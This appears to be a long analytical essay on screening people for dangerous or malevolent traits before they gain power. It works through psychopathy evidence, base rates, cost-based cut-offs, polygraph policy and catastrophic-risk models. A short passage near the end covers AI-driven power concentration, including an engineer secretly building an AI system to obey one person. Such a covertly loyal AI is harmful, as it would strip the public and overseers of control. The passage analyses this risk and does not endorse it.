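Even a test that measures a trait perfectly may predict harm poorly. The best summary of the evidence for psychopathy is *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews) by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo. They found 33 meta-analyses and pooled 17 results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. The correlation between psychopathy scores and dangerousness was 0.284 (95% interval 0.233 to 0.336).

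That is a strong result for psychology. The correlation is similar to that between criminal history and later violence and reoffending, and slightly below that of the best tools for assessing offenders' risk. But psychopathy scores account for only about 8% of the variation in dangerousness. Gillespie and colleagues convert the correlation to a difference of 0.59 standard deviations between dangerous people and others. On the bell-curve model, this gives an AUC of about 0.66. A cut-off that flags 16% of harmless people would catch about 34% of dangerous ones, for a likelihood ratio of 2.1. These figures are rough because the conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag would raise the chance that someone is dangerous to about 0.2%.

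The correlation was higher for questionnaires (0.335) than for clinicians' ratings (0.210), although clinicians should be harder to fool. One possible reason is that many questionnaire studies also asked people to report their own aggression. Someone who admits to bad attitudes will probably admit to bad behaviour too, which raises the correlation without making the questionnaire better at predicting what people do. The studies that used clinicians' ratings also involved more prisoners and patients, whose histories of crime and illness explain some of the differences in their behaviour.

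Gillespie and colleagues counted reoffending, breaking prison rules, self-reported aggression and aggression in laboratory tasks as dangerousness. None of these is much like ordering a massacre from an office. Some measures of psychopathy also include past antisocial behaviour, so part of the correlation may only show that people who have broken rules break them again. The researchers had hoped to separate callousness from impulsiveness, but too few reviews reported results in a usable form. Separating the two would matter most for candidates who are callous and self-controlled. Gillespie and colleagues agree with other researchers that nobody should make a life-or-death decision about a person from a single test.

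A questionnaire score can correlate with cheating and still be a poor way to screen for it. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad*, Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024) gave 751 volunteers a questionnaire measuring four dark personality traits, then 20 number puzzles, with a chance of a €10 prize for the best performers. The last seven puzzles had no solution, so the researchers classified the 74 people who reported solving more than 13 as liars. On average, liars scored higher on all four traits, but the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the researchers could find no useful cut-off.

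A psychopathy score of 27 to 31 out of 35 was about six times as common among liars as among honest people. That is a higher likelihood ratio than the example test's, but only about four liars (5.4%) and six honest people scored in this range. The volunteers also had nothing to gain by faking the questionnaire, and some of the supposed liars may have miscounted their solutions.

### Combining two tests

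A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that everyone takes two tests, each as accurate as the example test, and that errors on one are unrelated to errors on the other. If the screen flags only people who fail both tests, it catches 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%, of dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6%, of harmless people. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who fails both tests has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, as calculated earlier.

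If the screen instead flags anyone who fails either test, it misses a dangerous person only when they pass both, which happens 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). The screen catches the other 96%, but it also flags about 29% of harmless people, because only about 71% (0.84 × 0.84) pass both tests.

Requiring two flags produces fewer false positives than making one test stricter, at the same sensitivity. On the bell-curve model, a stricter cut-off that reduced the example test's sensitivity to 64% would still wrongly flag 7% of harmless people, compared with 2.6% for the pair. Adding the two scores works better still, because the total reflects how badly a person failed, not just whether they failed. With independent errors, a cut-off on the total can catch 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flag only 4% of harmless ones.

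Requiring people to fail more tests before being flagged could make the flags more reliable, but it would also miss more dangerous people. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a person would have to fail five independent tests before being more likely dangerous than harmless, and only a third of dangerous people would fail all five.

### When every referee makes the same mistake

These calculations assume independent errors, but the interviewer and the referees may all misjudge a candidate for the same reason, such as the candidate's charm or bluntness.

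Suppose that 15% of dangerous people are charming enough to pass every test of this kind, and that 10% of harmless people are abrasive enough to fail every one. The other people's errors are independent, and each test still has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%. The last column assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Screen | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
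|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Fails both, independent errors | 64% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Fails both, shared errors | 75% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Fails either, independent errors | 96% | 29% | 0.3% |
| Fails either, shared errors | 85% | 22% | 0.4% |

When two tests share errors, requiring a flag from both raises the chance that a flagged person is dangerous only from 0.5% to 0.7%. A stricter cut-off on a single test would do almost as well. A third test of the same kind would not help, because the people flagged by both tests are nearly all dangerous people who lack charm or harmless people who lack tact, and it would flag most of them again.

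There is a simple formula for how much several opinions are worth together. If k referees are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

k/(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent referees. With ρ = 0.5, ten referees are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. Someone who has already asked two referees should usually look for a different kind of evidence instead of a third referee.

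References don't rely on candidates to describe themselves, but candidates can still influence them. Althaus and Baumann note that malevolent people may have charmed former friends and colleagues, or may bribe them. Clare Diane Harris added that referees might fear retaliation even when promised anonymity. Another commenter objected that such people often struggle to stay undiscovered and have to keep changing social circles. Harris partly agreed, at least for candidates who don't yet have much power and can't work out who said what.

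The best source to combine with an interview is therefore one that charm can't affect, such as court records or company accounts. These can also be wrong, because a careful person leaves few records and a litigious rival can create many. But there is less reason to expect them to be wrong about the same people as the interview.

### Investigating the people a test flags

A follow-up investigation works like a second test that only flagged people take. A candidate loses the position only after failing both, so the investigation can reduce false positives but can't find anyone the first test missed.

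In the central example of 10,000 people, the first test flags 8 dangerous people and 1,598 harmless ones. Suppose investigators then examine everyone flagged, correctly identifying 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly accusing 1% of the harmless ones. They would accuse about 7 dangerous people and 16 harmless ones, so about 31% of those accused would be dangerous. They would investigate only 1,606 people instead of 10,000, but even perfect investigators would miss the two dangerous people who passed the first test.

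The 1% might be too optimistic if the investigators know who was flagged. An ambiguous story about a quarrel with a colleague can look sinister once a test has called someone callous, so the first test's mistake can lead the investigators to make the same one. One remedy is to mix in some people who passed, without telling the investigators which ones they are. This could help measure how often investigators accuse people at random. It would barely help estimate how many dangerous people the first test misses, since 400 of the cleared people would include on average only 0.1 dangerous ones.

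### Spreading checks over people of unequal risk

William Press (2009) showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that when investigators can't examine everyone, starting with the people who seem most dangerous is, under certain conditions, a poor use of their time. Press considered a population of N people, exactly one of whom is guilty. The authorities know each person's probability p of being guilty, but they choose people for checks at random and keep no record of whom they have already cleared, as at an airport.

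If each check falls on a given person with probability q, it takes 1/q checks on average to reach that person. If p is the probability that a person is guilty, the expected number of checks needed to find the guilty person is the sum of p/q across the population. This sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p. In the example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone with nine times the average traveller's risk should get three times as many checks.

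Suppose there are 1,000 people, and 100 of them each have nine times the risk of each of the other 900. The expected numbers of checks are then:

| How the authorities choose whom to check | Expected checks |
|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 800 |
| Each person once, highest risk first | about 300 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk works no better than ignoring risk, because the authorities keep re-examining the same innocent people in the high-risk group. Checking them in proportion to the square root of their risk reduces this waste, but keeping a list of people already cleared reduces it far more.

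The square-root rule also assumes that the authorities have unlimited chances to catch the terrorist. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that a terrorist who gets past one checkpoint may blow up the plane, so the authorities should minimise the chance of escape on the first attempt. They would do this by checking the passengers with the highest risk. In Meng's example, they can check 220 of 880 passengers, whose risks vary widely. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time if the authorities choose passengers at random, 34% under the square-root rule and 15% if they check the riskiest passengers.

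A board choosing a leader is closer to Meng's situation, because it keeps records and may have only one chance to stop a dangerous candidate. The square-root rule is better suited to repeated random audits of people already in office, if an official who passes one audit can still be selected for the next.

Both results require accurate estimates of each person's risk, which nobody has for malevolent traits. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) reports that Press later favoured checking everyone equally often, partly because this is robust against false assumptions. Meng also warned that terrorists may learn to exploit any unequal policy. Similarly, a candidate who knew that a board investigated only people with a reputation for cruelty would protect their reputation.

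Press also considered checks that sometimes fail. If each check of the guilty person succeeds with probability s, the best q is proportional to the square root of p/s. Someone whom a check would expose only a quarter of the time should therefore be checked twice as often as an equally risky person whom it would always expose. But this assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a candidate charms every interviewer, more interviews will never expose them, and the board would do better to examine their accounts instead.

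## Setting the cut-off when the two errors have different costs

Whoever sets a cut-off decides how many harmless people to exclude for each dangerous person stopped. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, call that trade-off an inherently subjective value judgement. Once someone has made that judgement, they can calculate the cut-off with simple arithmetic.

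### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a candidate has a probability P of being dangerous. Write C(FP) for the cost of excluding a harmless person and C(FN) for the cost of appointing a dangerous one. Exclusion is a mistake only if the candidate is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C(FP). Appointment is a mistake only if the candidate is dangerous, so its expected cost is P × C(FN). Exclusion is cheaper when P × C(FN) is larger than (1 − P) × C(FP), which rearranges to

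**P > C(FP)/(C(FP) + C(FN)).**

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the errors are equally bad, the board should exclude anyone who is more likely dangerous than harmless. If missing a dangerous person is 99 times as bad as excluding a harmless one, it should exclude anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above 1%.

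The percentage of correct results, which counts a false positive and a missed case as equally bad, is still a common measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. They found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers relied on this measure.

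A medical example shows how much the ratio matters. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They assume that severe illness or death follows in 95% of missed cancers, 15% of treated cancers and 5% of unnecessary operations. Treating 100 cancers therefore prevents 80 bad outcomes, while operating on 100 benign tumours causes 5, so the threshold for surgery is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that minimises the number of mistakes is 31%. Lowering the threshold from 31% to 6% raises the share of cancers found from 88% to 98%, but also raises the share of benign tumours flagged from 15% to 39%.

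Wynants and colleagues use 80 in the formula instead of 95 because treatment doesn't save everyone. Similarly, C(FN) in a screen for power should include only the harm that exclusion prevents. If a rejected candidate would take a similar post elsewhere and do half as much damage there, exclusion prevents only half the harm.

For the example test at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule gives the same break-even ratio as before. Excluding everyone the test flags is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least about 200 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion.

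If a missed case is bad enough, it even pays to exclude the people who pass. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, compares the expected costs of treating nobody, treating everybody and following the test. Applied to the example test, and ignoring the cost of testing, this gives two break-even ratios for each base rate:

| Base rate | Excluding flagged people pays if a missed case is at least | Excluding cleared people pays too if a missed case is at least |
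|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 times as bad | 4,200 times as bad |
| 1% | 20 times as bad | 420 times as bad |
| 10% | 1.8 times as bad | 38 times as bad |

The test result should change a decision only if the ratio is between the two figures. The board should appoint people whether or not they pass if the ratio is below the lower figure, and appoint nobody from the group if it is above the higher figure. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) described the same three zones for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They advised withholding treatment when the probability of disease is low, treating without testing when it is high, and testing and following the result when it is in between.

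### How the best cut-off moves

If a wrongful exclusion counts as one unit of cost and a missed case as 200, the example test breaks even at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but a stricter cut-off would do better. Without a test, the ten dangerous people among 10,000 are all missed, for a total of 2,000 units. The example test misses two of them and wrongly excludes 1,598 harmless people, for a total of 1,998. The stricter cut-off, which catches 50% of dangerous people and flags 3.4% of harmless ones, misses five and wrongly excludes about 340, for a total of about 1,340.

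The stricter cut-off is better because people who score just above the example test's cut-off are much less likely to be dangerous than the average flagged person. In the bell-curve model, about 1 in 890 of them is dangerous, compared with 1 in 201 of all flagged people. The best cut-off is the score at which excluding a person would do as much expected harm as not excluding them.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the general formula, which dates from work on radar signals in the 1950s. At the best cut-off, a dangerous person is this many times as likely as a harmless one to get exactly that score:

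(1 − p)/p × C(FP)/C(FN),

where p is the base rate. (Their version also includes the benefits of correct decisions.) For an instrument with an AUC of 0.90, the bell-curve model gives these results at the best cut-off:

| Base rate | Missed case 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad | 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | catches 5%, wrongly flags 0.03% | catches 36%, wrongly flags 1.5% | catches 82%, wrongly flags 18% |
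| 1% | catches 36%, wrongly flags 1.5% | catches 82%, wrongly flags 18% | catches 99%, wrongly flags 64% |
| 10% | catches 83%, wrongly flags 20% | catches 99%, wrongly flags 66% | catches over 99.9%, wrongly flags 95% |

A tenfold rise in the cost ratio moves the cut-off about as far as a tenfold rise in the base rate. Two officials with the same values can therefore want very different cut-offs if they disagree about how common dangerous candidates are. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue more generally that setting a threshold for scientific evidence requires the base rate as well as values.

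Test developers often avoid weighing the costs of the two errors by choosing the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, known as the Youden index. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this choice implicitly sets a cost ratio that varies with the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, a missed case counts as 9 times as bad as a false positive, and at 0.1% as 999 times as bad. Scurich and colleagues use this sum to pick an "optimal" cut-off in an introductory example, although their main analysis requires explicit costs.

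Few officials could name an exact ratio, but Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the lowest and highest number of false positives a person would tolerate to find one true case. Suppose the members of a selection board give answers between 20 and 500. Their thresholds for exclusion then run from about 4.8% down to 0.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag from the example test implies a 0.5% chance of danger, so the members will disagree about whether to exclude the person. At a base rate of 10%, the chance is 36%, and they should all vote to exclude.

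The National Research Council recommended considering which sensitivities are available for the polygraph, how many false positives each would produce, and whether any combination is acceptable. It did not advocate calculating costs and benefits on a single scale. It saw no scientific basis for comparing, for example, morale at a laboratory with a slightly better chance of catching a spy, and reasonable people disagree about such things. A range of ratios fits this advice better than a single number.

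### What a false positive costs

The National Research Council judged that a false positive does much less harm when an agency refuses an applicant than when it removes an employee. The applicant is disappointed and has to look for another job. The employee may have skills that are useless elsewhere, and the agency has to train a replacement. Specialists are also harder to replace, so wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist probably harms both the person and the agency more than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener.

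Even an unresolved result can damage a career. The Council cites the Webster Commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, which devastated morale. Employees the test never flagged may also work less well if they know a routine test could put their loyalty in doubt. A label such as "psychopath" could do more damage than an unresolved polygraph, because it describes what someone is and would be hard to disprove.

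The prospect of being tested will deter some good people from applying. Suppose it deters 10% of the harmless people among 10,000 potential candidates, but none of the dangerous ones. Then 999 harmless people stay away, and the test flags another 1,439. If losing someone either way is equally bad, the break-even ratio rises from 200 to about 305. The people who stay away could easily be the more scrupulous ones, since a confident liar has less reason to worry.

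If a flag leads to an investigation instead of exclusion, the burden falls mainly on the investigators, who then have less time to follow up actual evidence of misconduct.

The political harm of a false positive is harder to estimate. Althaus and Baumann hope that a valid test could objectively settle whether someone has good intentions, because people can easily dismiss an accusation of malevolence as slander without objective evidence. But if people trusted the test, a false label would do more damage. A government could publish a score instead of having to argue that its opponent is a psychopath. It might not even need to falsify the score, since the example test would eventually flag an honest opponent if the government tested enough of them. Althaus and Baumann also write that people are too eager to see their political opponents as malevolent, so the public might accept the result without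 asking about the error rate.

### "Suspicious" and "friendly" cut-offs

The National Research Council calls a cut-off "suspicious" if it catches a large share of guilty people and "friendly" if it catches only a small share. Several American agencies appeared to use friendly cut-offs. In 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph tests that the Department of Defense reported in 2001, only 290 people (3%) showed significant reactions or gave substantive information. On the bell-curve model, a cut-off that flags 3% of innocent people catches about 47% of guilty ones if the AUC is 0.90, and about 25% if it is 0.80.

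The main argument for such a policy is deterrence. An employee who is tempted to sell secrets may decide against it because a test is approaching, especially if nobody outside the agency knows how strict the test is. The Council thought some deterrent effect was likely but noted a striking lack of evidence about what produces it. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, so even a useless test could deter spies for as long as they believed it worked.

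Random selection can also make a screen harder to exploit. Scurich and colleagues report that the US Transportation Security Administration selects passengers for quicker checks partly at random. Low-risk passengers are more likely to be selected, but not certain to be, so a terrorist can't count on recruiting someone who always gets the lighter check.

Deterrence is a weaker argument for a personality screen than for a screen for spies, because people can decide not to spy but a sadist can't decide to lose the trait before the test. The screen might discourage some dangerous people from applying, or from mistreating colleagues who could later give evidence. But it could just as well lead them to prepare for the test.

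Friendly cut-offs also carry more risk of false security. Suppose all 10,000 people in the central example would get posts if there were no test. The example test reduces the number of dangerous people in power from ten to two. If colleagues trust those two so much that each does more than five times as much harm as they otherwise would, the screen increases total harm, even before counting false positives. With a friendly cut-off that catches 20%, eight dangerous people remain, and the harm from each needs to rise by only 25% to cancel the benefit.

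An agency that relies on the polygraph to deter spies wants potential spies to believe in the test and its own officials to doubt it, which is difficult because the officials take the test too. The Council considered overconfidence among officials the greater danger, and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on in employee screening at either kind of cut-off.

### Filling one post from many candidates

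These costs look different when a board has one post to fill. Suppose 20 good people apply, and the board appoints the most capable one the example test clears.

A clear result reduces the odds that someone is dangerous to about 24% of their former level (0.20/0.84). For any rare trait, the chance of appointing a dangerous person falls by almost the same proportion. If the base rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 1 in 420,000.

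A flag is still almost always wrong, but it does little damage here because 19 of the 20 candidates would not get the post anyway. The test changes the outcome only when it flags the board's first choice, which happens about 16% of the time. The post then goes to someone else who is almost certainly harmless. If ability follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the flags, screening lowers the average ability of the person appointed by about 0.08 standard deviations.

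The expected-cost rule still applies. The break-even ratio is about 210, slightly higher than before because the replacement could also be dangerous. But wrongly rejecting the best candidate now means losing the difference between that candidate and the next best, instead of ruining a career. Appointing a tyrant is easily 210 times as bad as appointing the second-best applicant.

The board can then use a cut-off that flags more people, as the National Research Council recommends when false positives do little harm. On the bell-curve model, a cut-off that catches 95% of dangerous people also flags 43% of harmless ones, and it reduces the chance of a dangerous appointment to about 9% of its former level. About 11 of the 20 candidates would still pass.

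This argument assumes that able replacements are available. With only two finalists, the expected loss of ability from using the example test roughly doubles, to about 0.15 standard deviations. If the test flags both, the board has to appoint one of them anyway or start again. Some candidates also have no close substitute, such as a party leader who is the only person able to hold a coalition together.

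The calculation also requires the test's errors to be unrelated to ability. They may be related, since historians' ratings suggest that bolder American presidents performed better. A test that mistakes boldness for psychopathy would flag strong candidates more often than weak ones, and the replacements would be worse than the calculation assumes.

Nobody outside the board should learn who failed. A harmless person loses little by being passed over once for a post that 19 others also wanted. But if the result becomes public, or if every employer uses the same test, a blunt but kind person could be turned down everywhere, and these small losses would add up to a lost career.

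A dangerous candidate can also keep applying to different boards. If the errors of the boards' tests are independent, someone with an 80% chance of failing each test has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, so protecting a single post doesn't keep that person out of power altogether. The 24% figure also assumes that the test stays accurate when candidates lie. If faking reduces the sensitivity to 30%, as in the earlier example, the chance of appointing a dangerous person falls only to 83% of its former level (0.70/0.84).

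### From detention to closer supervision

The same flag can justify one action but not another. Suppose that, to stop one dangerous person, an official would accept the following number of mistakes for each action. The numbers are illustrative, but most people would probably rank the actions similarly.

| Action | Acceptable mistakes per dangerous person stopped | Chance of danger needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
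|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | 1 | 50% | 999 |
| Dismissal | 20 | 4.8% | 50 |
| Refusal of a post | 200 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Closer supervision | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The example test has a likelihood ratio of 5, which just meets the standard for refusing someone a post but is far too low for dismissal or detention.

Detention decisions involve many mistakes even when the evidence is much stronger. Swets and colleagues describe the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a statistical rule developed on more than 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada, all of whom had faced a serious criminal charge. Over an average of about seven years after release, 115 of the 209 men with high scores (55%) committed a new violent offence, compared with 19% of those with low scores. Detaining all the high scorers would have prevented those 115 men from offending, but also detained 94 men with no recorded new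 violence. Among ordinary candidates for screening, the base rate is far lower and there is no criminal charge.

Jamie Harris prefers early screening partly because rejecting a candidate is easier than firing an employee. Weighing the harm from each error also supports early screening, but people usually gain power in steps, and a dangerous person could do more harm after each promotion. A government might therefore accept a weak flag as a reason not to make someone defence minister, while leaving them in their current job.

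In the bottom row of the table, the required likelihood ratio is 1, so the action is worthwhile without any test. If supervising 1,000 harmless people is an acceptable burden for each dangerous person supervised, the government should supervise everyone who holds the post. Audits and independent courts work this way. They also constrain the dangerous people whom a test would miss, without requiring anyone to be labelled dangerous.

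Harris quotes a reader who suggests making candidates take a test before an election and publishing the results. This leaves the decision with the public, and each voter can judge how bad each error is. But it also makes every false positive public. If ten harmless people compete in a primary, there is an 83% chance that the example test flags at least one of them. Publishing a probability, such as 1 in 201, would mislead voters less than publishing the word "failed", though rivals would probably still use that word in their advertisements.

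### Judging people by traits

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a test of malevolence may discriminate unfairly, because it means judging people by innate characteristics they can't change instead of only by what they have done. No calculation of costs can settle this objection. A callous person who has always treated others decently might reasonably feel that this record should count for more than a brain scan.

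"Innate" is too strong a word for these traits. Althaus and Baumann attribute roughly 30% to 50% of the variation in adult personality to genes. But they also note that malevolence has no established treatment, so a person who fails the test can't do much to change the trait, whatever its cause.

They reply that selection already works this way. Employers choose people partly for intelligence, which is also largely beyond a person's control. For a top-secret security clearance, American investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, and review medical and psychiatric records. People would not accept this scrutiny for a routine job but do accept it when the stakes are high. Clare Diane Harris, commenting on Jamie Harris's essay, adds that New Zealand requires people who hold clearances to show integrity, which it defines as honesty, trustworthiness and loyalty. She also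 notes that pilots typically need a brain-wave test for signs of epilepsy, though there is reportedly not enough evidence that the test is beneficial.

The comparison with security clearances works well for refusing someone a post of great power, because nobody is entitled to one and voters often reject people for their character. It works less well for a test based only on questionnaires or scans. Clearance investigators rely largely on what a person has done and what others have seen, which the person can sometimes dispute, whereas a candidate who disagrees with a brain scan can dispute only the method.

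When the trait is rare, nearly everyone the example test flags lacks it. Someone who thinks that punishing innocent people is wrong in itself will therefore reject detaining people because they test positive, however large the cost ratio. The same person could consistently accept using the test to choose among 20 job applicants, because the 19 who don't get the job have not been punished.

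## When one missed person could cause a catastrophe

A test can miss only a few dangerous people and still leave a large group unsafe. Suppose 1,000 people have access to a technology that any one of them could use to kill millions. The group is unsafe if even one of them is dangerous.

Let q be the probability that any given person with access is dangerous. If one person's traits tell us nothing about another's, the chance that all N people are harmless is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is

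**1 − (1 − q)^N.**

Without a screen, q is the base rate, which is 1 in 1,000 in the central example. If only people who pass the example test get access, q falls to 1 in 4,197.

| People with access | Chance of at least one dangerous person, no screen | After the example test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 91% |

In a group of ten or a hundred, the test reduces the chance that the group contains a dangerous person to about a quarter of what it was. In a group of 10,000, it barely changes that chance, because the group still contains 2.4 dangerous people on average, down from 10. If each of them could do only limited damage, this reduction would be valuable because it would prevent about three-quarters of the expected harm. It is much less valuable if one person is enough to cause the whole catastrophe.

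For the chance of at least one dangerous person among 1,000 people who pass to stay at 1%, no more than about 1 in 99,500 of those who pass can be dangerous. If the false positive rate stays at 16%, the sensitivity would have to rise from 80% to about 99.2%, which requires an AUC of about 0.99 on the bell-curve model. The example test could meet the target only with a cut-off that flags about 90% of harmless people, so the institution would have to test roughly 10,000 people to fill 1,000 posts.

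Uncertainty about the base rate also changes the chance that a group includes at least one dangerous person. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000, which averages 1 in 1,000. Among 1,000 unscreened people, the chance is 10% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one. The average is 47%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 1 in 1,000.

These figures are all chances that a dangerous person is present. The chance of a catastrophe is lower because many dangerous people would never use the technology. If a tenth of dangerous people would use it, and nobody else would, the chance of a catastrophe among 1,000 people is about 9.5% without the test and 2.4% with it.

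### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never build one, but some would, out of ideological hatred, for revenge or extortion, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom uses the term **apocalyptic residual** for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and he finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

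If exactly one person in a million is dangerous, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 dangerous people. If everyone took the example test, and it worked as well on these people as on others, it would miss 1,600. It would also flag about 1.28 billion harmless people, or 200,000 for each dangerous person it caught.

Bostrom argues that if a single attacker is enough, shrinking the residual doesn't help unless it shrinks to zero. Other technologies might require many attackers, such as one for each of several hundred cities. Even so, he thinks halving the residual would reduce the risk by only something like 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be.

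A simple calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, and the probability of that is about 8%. Removing 80% of the residual, as the example test would, reduces the risk by about 18%.

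Screening is more useful while few people can use a technology. Bostrom's example is a biological technique that at first only experts in a particular type of laboratory can use. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could reduce the risk for a few years and give governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimated how many people might soon have such skills by counting those who had written scientific articles on genetic techniques. About 180,000 people had written at least five in eight years. If one in a million of them belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that the group contains at least one such person is 16%. Screening with the example test would lower that chance to about 4%.

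But the test would probably do worse than that, because people who act out of ideology or delusion may have no malevolent traits. It also wouldn't stop well-meaning people who make a terrible mistake. Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, it becomes nearly certain that someone will, even if they all share the same goals and differ only in judgement. A single scientist could cause a catastrophe by publishing a weapon design in the mistaken belief that it would make the world safer.

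### How long until someone acts?

Sotos, a physician, models the chance that people act instead of the chance that dangerous people are present. Let E be the number of people, groups or governments able to end technical civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then

(1 − P)^(E × y).

This is the same formula as before, with years of access per person in place of people. When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

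If 10,000 people have the means to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using them, the median time until a catastrophe is about 700 years, and the chance of one reaches 1% after about ten years. If a million people have the means, each person's yearly chance of using them (P) must be one in a billion to give the same result. Sotos gets to a million by imagining hospitals around the world whose staff engineer viruses for cancer patients every working day, and suspects that human nature makes so low a P impossible. If the number of people with the means (E) grows by 2% a year, the median also falls, from 700 years to about 135.

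The values of P are illustrative, since nobody has measured P. The results also depend heavily on Sotos's assumption that the first attack always ends civilisation. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, each of 10 billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper's civilisation lasts 8,000 years on average. Sotos's formula would give the same civilisation a median lifespan of about six hours.

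In Sotos's basic model everyone has the same P, so a personality test could not single out more dangerous people. Screening helps only if some people are much more dangerous than others and the test can identify them. Sotos suggests dividing the population into groups with different values of P, which makes it possible to estimate the benefit of screening.

Suppose that, in the case with 10,000 people and a median of 700 years, ten people are dangerous and account for 90% of the yearly risk. If the authorities replace everyone who fails the example test with someone who passes, the total risk falls by 69% and the median rises to about 2,200 years. But if the ten dangerous people account for only 10% of the risk, the total risk falls by 8% and the median rises to about 750 years. Sotos's P covers accidents, folly and badly designed safeguards as well as malice, so the second case may be closer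 to the truth for some technologies.

### One person in sole control

So far, very few people have been able to end civilisation. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Even with two people, for civilisation to have a median survival of 1,000 years, each can have at most a 0.035% chance per year of ending it.

When one person has sole control, the chance that this person is dangerous is q. The example test reduces the risk by about three-quarters, as it does for any small group. But q may be far above 1 in 1,000, because competition for power can favour dangerous people. If 5% of the people who reach such a position are dangerous, 1.2% of those who pass the test are dangerous.

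Each successor is another chance for a dangerous person to take over, so the formula for many people also applies to a series of rulers. At a base rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 successive rulers is dangerous is 64%, but it falls to 22% if all of them passed the test.

A successor can also undo the damage. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than his own, and after his death the Egyptians gradually returned to the old ones. But if even one dangerous ruler established the permanent dictatorship that Althaus and Baumann fear, no successor could undo the damage. This is a reason to worry about malevolence in particular and not only incompetence, because a malevolent ruler may want the damage to be permanent, while a careless one has little reason to make their mistakes last.

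According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, if AI systems run much of the economy, government and military, whoever chooses those systems' goals could make all the important decisions about the future. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* points out that rulers have needed many soldiers to obey them, and that armies of drones or robots would remove that check.

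According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, though that is still far from one person having sole control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. It adds that spreading the technology widely isn't necessarily safe either, since the technology may become harder to monitor.

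A gradual loss of control by everyone else could matter as much as a sudden seizure of power. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that people are less able to resist a power grab once they have lost their economic importance, and may not notice one if they can't find out what is happening. Screening candidates does not address either problem.

A screen for official leaders also misses anyone who could take control without holding the top post, such as a spy, a hacker, or an engineer who secretly builds an AI system to obey one person. If 200 engineers could do this, and 1 in 1,000 people is dangerous, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the engineers is dangerous. Testing only the chief executive would not change that chance, but testing all 200 engineers would reduce it to about 5%.

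### Do enormous stakes justify any number of false positives?

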